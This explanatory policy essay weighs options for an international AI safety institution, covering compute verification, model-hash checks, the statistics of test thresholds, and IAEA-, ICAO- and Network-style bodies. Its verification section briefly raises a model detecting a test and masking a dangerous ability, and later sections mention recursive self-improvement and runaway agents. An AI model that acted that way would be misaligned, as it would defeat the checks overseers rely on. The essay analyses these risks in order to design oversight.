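- Signatories will strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies made safety commitments, including a promise not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The French presidency presented the Paris declaration as the first to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response, but it was new mainly because companies and governments signed the same text. They did not agree on shared limits to replace the companies' own.

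Signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. This could mean a lot in the EU, which has such standards or is writing them, but very little in a country without any. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents but told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

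In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the official Canadian version leaves out verification. The omission may be a drafting slip, but verification is also the function that the major powers would probably find hardest to accept.

### What would an institution need to know?

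#### Setting standards

To set a safety standard, an institution needs a test that different laboratories can repeat, evidence that the test's scores predict what happens in real use, and a limit on acceptable risk. The limit is a political choice. Technical work should supply the test and the evidence, but so far it has done so only in part. The Network has agreed on how to run and report automated tests of ability, but its members are still working on how to test agents, and two of its institutes got very different safety scores from the same scenarios.

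UK AISI wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. It said this in a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked it to publish on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A new institution could therefore not yet write a standard that certifies a highly capable agent as safe.

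It could still set common rules for what a test report must contain, how to describe serious incidents and how quickly to report them. The Paris repository would be a sensible place to start, because a common format is useful even when results differ. An institute in Nairobi, for example, could see which settings a British tester had used and check whether they explained any difference in their scores.

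#### Enabling verification

Verification could mean checking how much computation a developer used, whether the model it sells is the one evaluators tested, or whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. Each check requires different knowledge, and institutes' current evaluations provide little of it.

Computation is the easiest to check, because large training runs are hard to hide. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. The run therefore needs

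10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, which an electricity company would certainly notice.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check how developers train large models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the record, while governments tracked sales so that nobody could collect a large number of undeclared chips. The scheme would need new chip software and access to data centres, and testing a finished model can't replace either.

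The method also becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. If better techniques cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the same ability would take about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts after two years. Inspectors would have to lower the threshold and visit many more sites, or accept that some dangerous models fall below it.

Checking that a developer sells the same model it submitted for testing is simpler in principle. Evaluators can calculate a short code from the model's weights, and the code changes if any weight does. But developers update their models often, and a company can change a model's behavior by changing its instructions or tools, without changing the weights. An inspector would need continuing access to the whole system, which few institutes have.

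Nobody can yet verify that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If testers fail to get help with a weapon from a model, they may have used poor prompts, or the model may have detected the test. A new institution could honestly certify only that a named team tried certain methods for a certain time without success. Governments would still find that useful, but it is much weaker than what most people understand by "verified".

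#### Convening states

An institution that calls governments together when a model crosses a threshold must be able to measure that threshold reliably. Training compute could serve as an early trigger, but a threshold based on test results would produce false alarms.

Suppose governments agreed to meet whenever a model passed at least half of a set of 156 dangerous tasks, the same number of tasks as in the Network's exercise on agents. A model with a true pass rate of 46% would reach 50% by luck about one time in six. If institutes tested ten such models, the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 80%.

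If governments met only when a model reached the threshold twice, the second time on fresh tasks, the chance of a false alarm from ten models would fall to about 25%. But the chance of missing a model with a true pass rate of 54% would rise from about 17% to about 31%. Governments would have to decide which mistake was worse. They could have technical staff hold a confidential call after one such result and require a second before ministers meet.

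Some thresholds depend on information that only developers have. Burnham is most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement. Testers can measure how well an agent does research tasks, but they would need information from inside the company to find out how much of its research is already done by agents. An institution could convene states on this subject only if developers had to report that information.

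A new institution would also need measures for governments to decide on, because an emergency meeting would achieve little if the tools for slowing AI development did not exist. In July, senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build those tools in case a slowdown became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

### Nuclear inspectors, aviation rules or a stronger Network?

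Stubb prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inside the UN, but he told Politico that he wants to keep the options open so that countries don't reject the idea merely because the body would be part of the UN. Støre pointed instead to the G7 and to Britain's coming presidency of the G20, both of which he considers more focused than the UN (DCNews summarises both interviews).

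#### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's accounts with what they find, using measurements, cameras and seals. They look for quantities big enough for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't punish anyone.

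AI has no equivalent of those 8 kilograms of plutonium. The dangerous amount of plutonium stays the same from year to year, while the computation needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling, and someone can copy a stolen model in hours. Advanced chips are the closest parallel, since they are physical objects that only a few factories make. An AI agency could count chips and inspect large data centres much as the IAEA inspects declared nuclear sites.

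An AI agency would also face the problem of undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme during their earlier visits to its declared facilities. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it. An AI agency that could inspect only the data centres on a government's own list could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

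The biggest difference is political. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported nuclear inspections, partly because they mostly restricted other countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept the inspections that apply to everyone else. Stubb and Støre would need almost the reverse, with countries that have no frontier models asking those that do to accept inspections. According to the UN Scientific Panel, 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States and China, so an agency without access to those two countries would have little to inspect.

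A later nuclear agreement might be easier to copy. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to quickly tell the IAEA and affected neighbours about an accident that could release radiation across its borders. The Paris signatories want something similar for AI. Such an agreement would not require inspections, but national laws would have to make companies report AI incidents to their governments, because companies usually learn of them first.

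#### The International Civil Aviation Organization

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes minimum standards that 193 member states apply through their own law. A government that can't meet a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference. If a government meets the minimum standards, other members must recognise the airworthiness certificates it issues. ICAO audits national authorities, which supervise individual airlines.

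The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a better model for AI than nuclear inspection in several ways. Countries could keep different laws above a common minimum, and auditors would need to visit a few dozen regulators instead of every developer. ICAO can't ground a plane, but the threat of exclusion from a market gives its seemingly voluntary system considerable force. The United States uses ICAO standards to rate foreign aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to American airports.

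Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an AI version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). The proposed organisation would certify countries, not companies. Members could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

Aviation has some advantages that AI lacks. A plane has to land somewhere, so a government can keep it out, whereas people can reach a model over the internet or download it. Crash investigators have decades of experience and can usually find a physical cause. A certified aircraft also behaves much the same a year later. Most countries already had an aviation authority for ICAO to audit, but few have staff who can test a frontier model. Certification would therefore have to wait, but governments could start declaring their differences now. A public list of which countries require which tests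 would already help developers and regulators.

#### A stronger Network

The least ambitious option is to give the Network a permanent secretariat, shared computing resources and written agreements on access to models. This would need no treaty, and the Paris signatories have already named the Network as a way to make evaluation results comparable and available to more countries. Members could give Kenya's staff the means to repeat a test themselves, and have a second institute check any alarming result within days.

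The Network has the knowledge for this but lacks the authority, because it can't oblige a developer to hand over a model and China isn't a member. Five of its ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore) signed the Call for Control at the launch. The other five include Britain, which has the most experienced testers, and the United States, which has most of the leading developers.

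A stronger Network looks like the best first step because it would improve the evidence that any larger institution would need. It would not be enough on its own, because countries outside the Network have no reason to accept decisions made by its ten members. Its results would also have to go to the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, where all 193 UN members can question them.

### What would the major powers accept?

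#### The United States

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. He wrote on social media that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

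Trump's speeches mostly mocked the warnings, but his position rests on a more serious argument. He sees AI as a race that the United States is winning. If American developers obeyed an international limit and Chinese developers secretly ignored it, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer. This is a reasonable objection to a binding cap on development, because nobody can yet reliably verify compliance. It is a weaker objection to sharing incident reports, which would do the United States little harm even if China's reports were incomplete.

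The administration also wants to be able to intervene itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the country must keep that ability without falling behind, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. In June, the Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Trump therefore objects to foreign control at least as much as to control in general.

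Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris talks in November, though the United States did not sign the declaration. His presence shows that the administration was willing to listen and perhaps wanted some influence over the text, but not that its policy had changed. On 2 December, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said he had discussed coordination with Trump but acknowledged that the administration still took a different view, according to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026).

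American companies are more willing. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris, and Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went to the UN to ask for oversight the day after Trump rejected it. A company can volunteer its own models for testing, but it can't commit its government to an inspection regime or defy an order to withhold a model from foreigners.

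#### China

China has asked for international cooperation on AI for years, but it has its own ideas about what form that should take. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. China presented it mainly as a way to share AI's benefits, align countries' rules and help developing countries build capacity. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping again said that no single country should dominate AI.

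Many governments would welcome this emphasis on capacity, which was also their main concern at the first Global Dialogue. An organisation based in Shanghai could train testers and help countries adapt open-weight models. But China's proposal does not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese developers or data centres, and the United States is unlikely to join a body that China founded. If a rival organisation formed, each could end up with standards that the other's members ignored.

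Chinese officials take the risks seriously. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI threatened national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump's AI Message*. A security ministry's concern could support cooperation against terrorists or runaway agents, but it could equally be a reason to keep foreigners out of Chinese laboratories.

The two governments might accept a private channel before they accept an institution. They were discussing one for AI concerns ahead of a summit planned for 24 September. Guterres urged them to follow the example of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow came to manage shared dangers while remaining rivals. A private channel would do part of an institution's job by bringing together the two countries that matter most, but everyone else would depend on them to pass on what they learned.

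#### Japan and Britain

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan took part in the Paris talks, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment, and offered the expertise of Japan's institute. She also stressed that countries could take different approaches to supervising models (Libnanews). This is consistent with Japan's 2025 AI law, which promotes the technology and contains no penalties for developers. Global News named Japan among the declaration's early supporters, but Japan is not on the official list of signatories.

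Takaichi's position is compatible with most of what an institution could do well now. Japan could use common test formats, share incident reports and take part in joint testing while keeping its own law. That position would be harder to reconcile with a body that decided when a developer had to stop.

Britain has the most detailed plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit on 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he has proposed four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. He also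 promised that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Britain signed neither of the autumn declarations, although Burnham joined the Paris call. This may be deliberate, since a government that wants Trump's agreement has reason to keep some distance from texts he dislikes. In September, Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

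Unlike the Paris signatories, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either could block a compact or weaken it until it required nothing new. The first three guardrails would need technical definitions before anyone could tell whether a country was following them. Britain can help write those definitions. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the British institute's funding at eight times the American institute's, which is about $10 million a year. The G20 has no permanent staff, so some other body would have to check compliance after the summit.

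### Could other countries start without them?

A coalition without the United States and China could achieve the most through shared testing. It could pay for more evaluators, run the same tests in several countries and publish the results in the format promised in Paris. It could test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, without anyone's permission. For closed models, it could hold Anthropic and OpenAI to their promise of independent evaluation.

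Access to unreleased models would remain the weak point, because the US government could again tell developers to withhold them from foreign testers. A coalition could reduce this risk by signing access agreements as a group, so that excluding one member's testers would mean excluding them all. That would make another such order politically harder to issue, though it couldn't prevent one.

The coalition has some power because developers want access to its members' wealthy markets. The EU alone has about 450 million people and a law that already binds developers. Canada, Australia, Singapore and others could require the same test report as the EU before their governments buy a model. A developer could then prepare one set of documents for a large group of customers, which would give it a good reason to cooperate.

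A company could still stay out, as Meta did in the EU with one of its models in 2024, and Washington could threaten tariffs on countries that restricted American products. The coalition would also hurt its own businesses if they lost access to the best models. Carney's government was in an awkward position because, days before the Paris talks, it was preparing to invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, one of the companies that signed.

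Market rules also can't reach a model that a developer never sells. The recursive self-improvement that worries Burnham would happen inside a company's own data centres, probably in California. An import ban would give the developer no reason to stop using such a model internally, and the coalition might not know the model existed.

Controls on the chip supply chain could, in theory, reach further. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on German optics. The Netherlands and Germany both signed the Call for Control. If they made exports conditional on safety inspections, the requirement would eventually affect every leading developer.

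In practice this would be slow and dangerous. Existing chips would keep working for years. ASML's machines contain American components, so the United States could retaliate by cutting off parts. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which supply other essential stages of chip production, were not among the signatories. European governments that depend on the United States for their defence are very unlikely to try it. A more realistic use of the supply chain would be to ask chip makers to build in the kind of record-keeping that Shavit described, so that the equipment is ready if Washington and Beijing ever agree to inspections.

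Some supporters want middle powers to go further and pool their computing power to train frontier models of their own. This would give them technical knowledge and something to bargain with, and make it harder for a foreign government to cut them off. But they would start with at most a tenth of the computing power in the largest known clusters, and another group racing to the frontier could worsen the problem they want to solve.

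Coalitions have written rules without the great powers before. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines has more than 160 members, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. It led members to destroy tens of millions of stockpiled mines and made the weapon less acceptable elsewhere. But those members had their own mines to destroy, while most signatories of the Call for Control have no frontier models to give up. In 2025, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the Call for Control, decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. They could also abandon an AI agreement if they came to see unrestricted AI as necessary for their defence.
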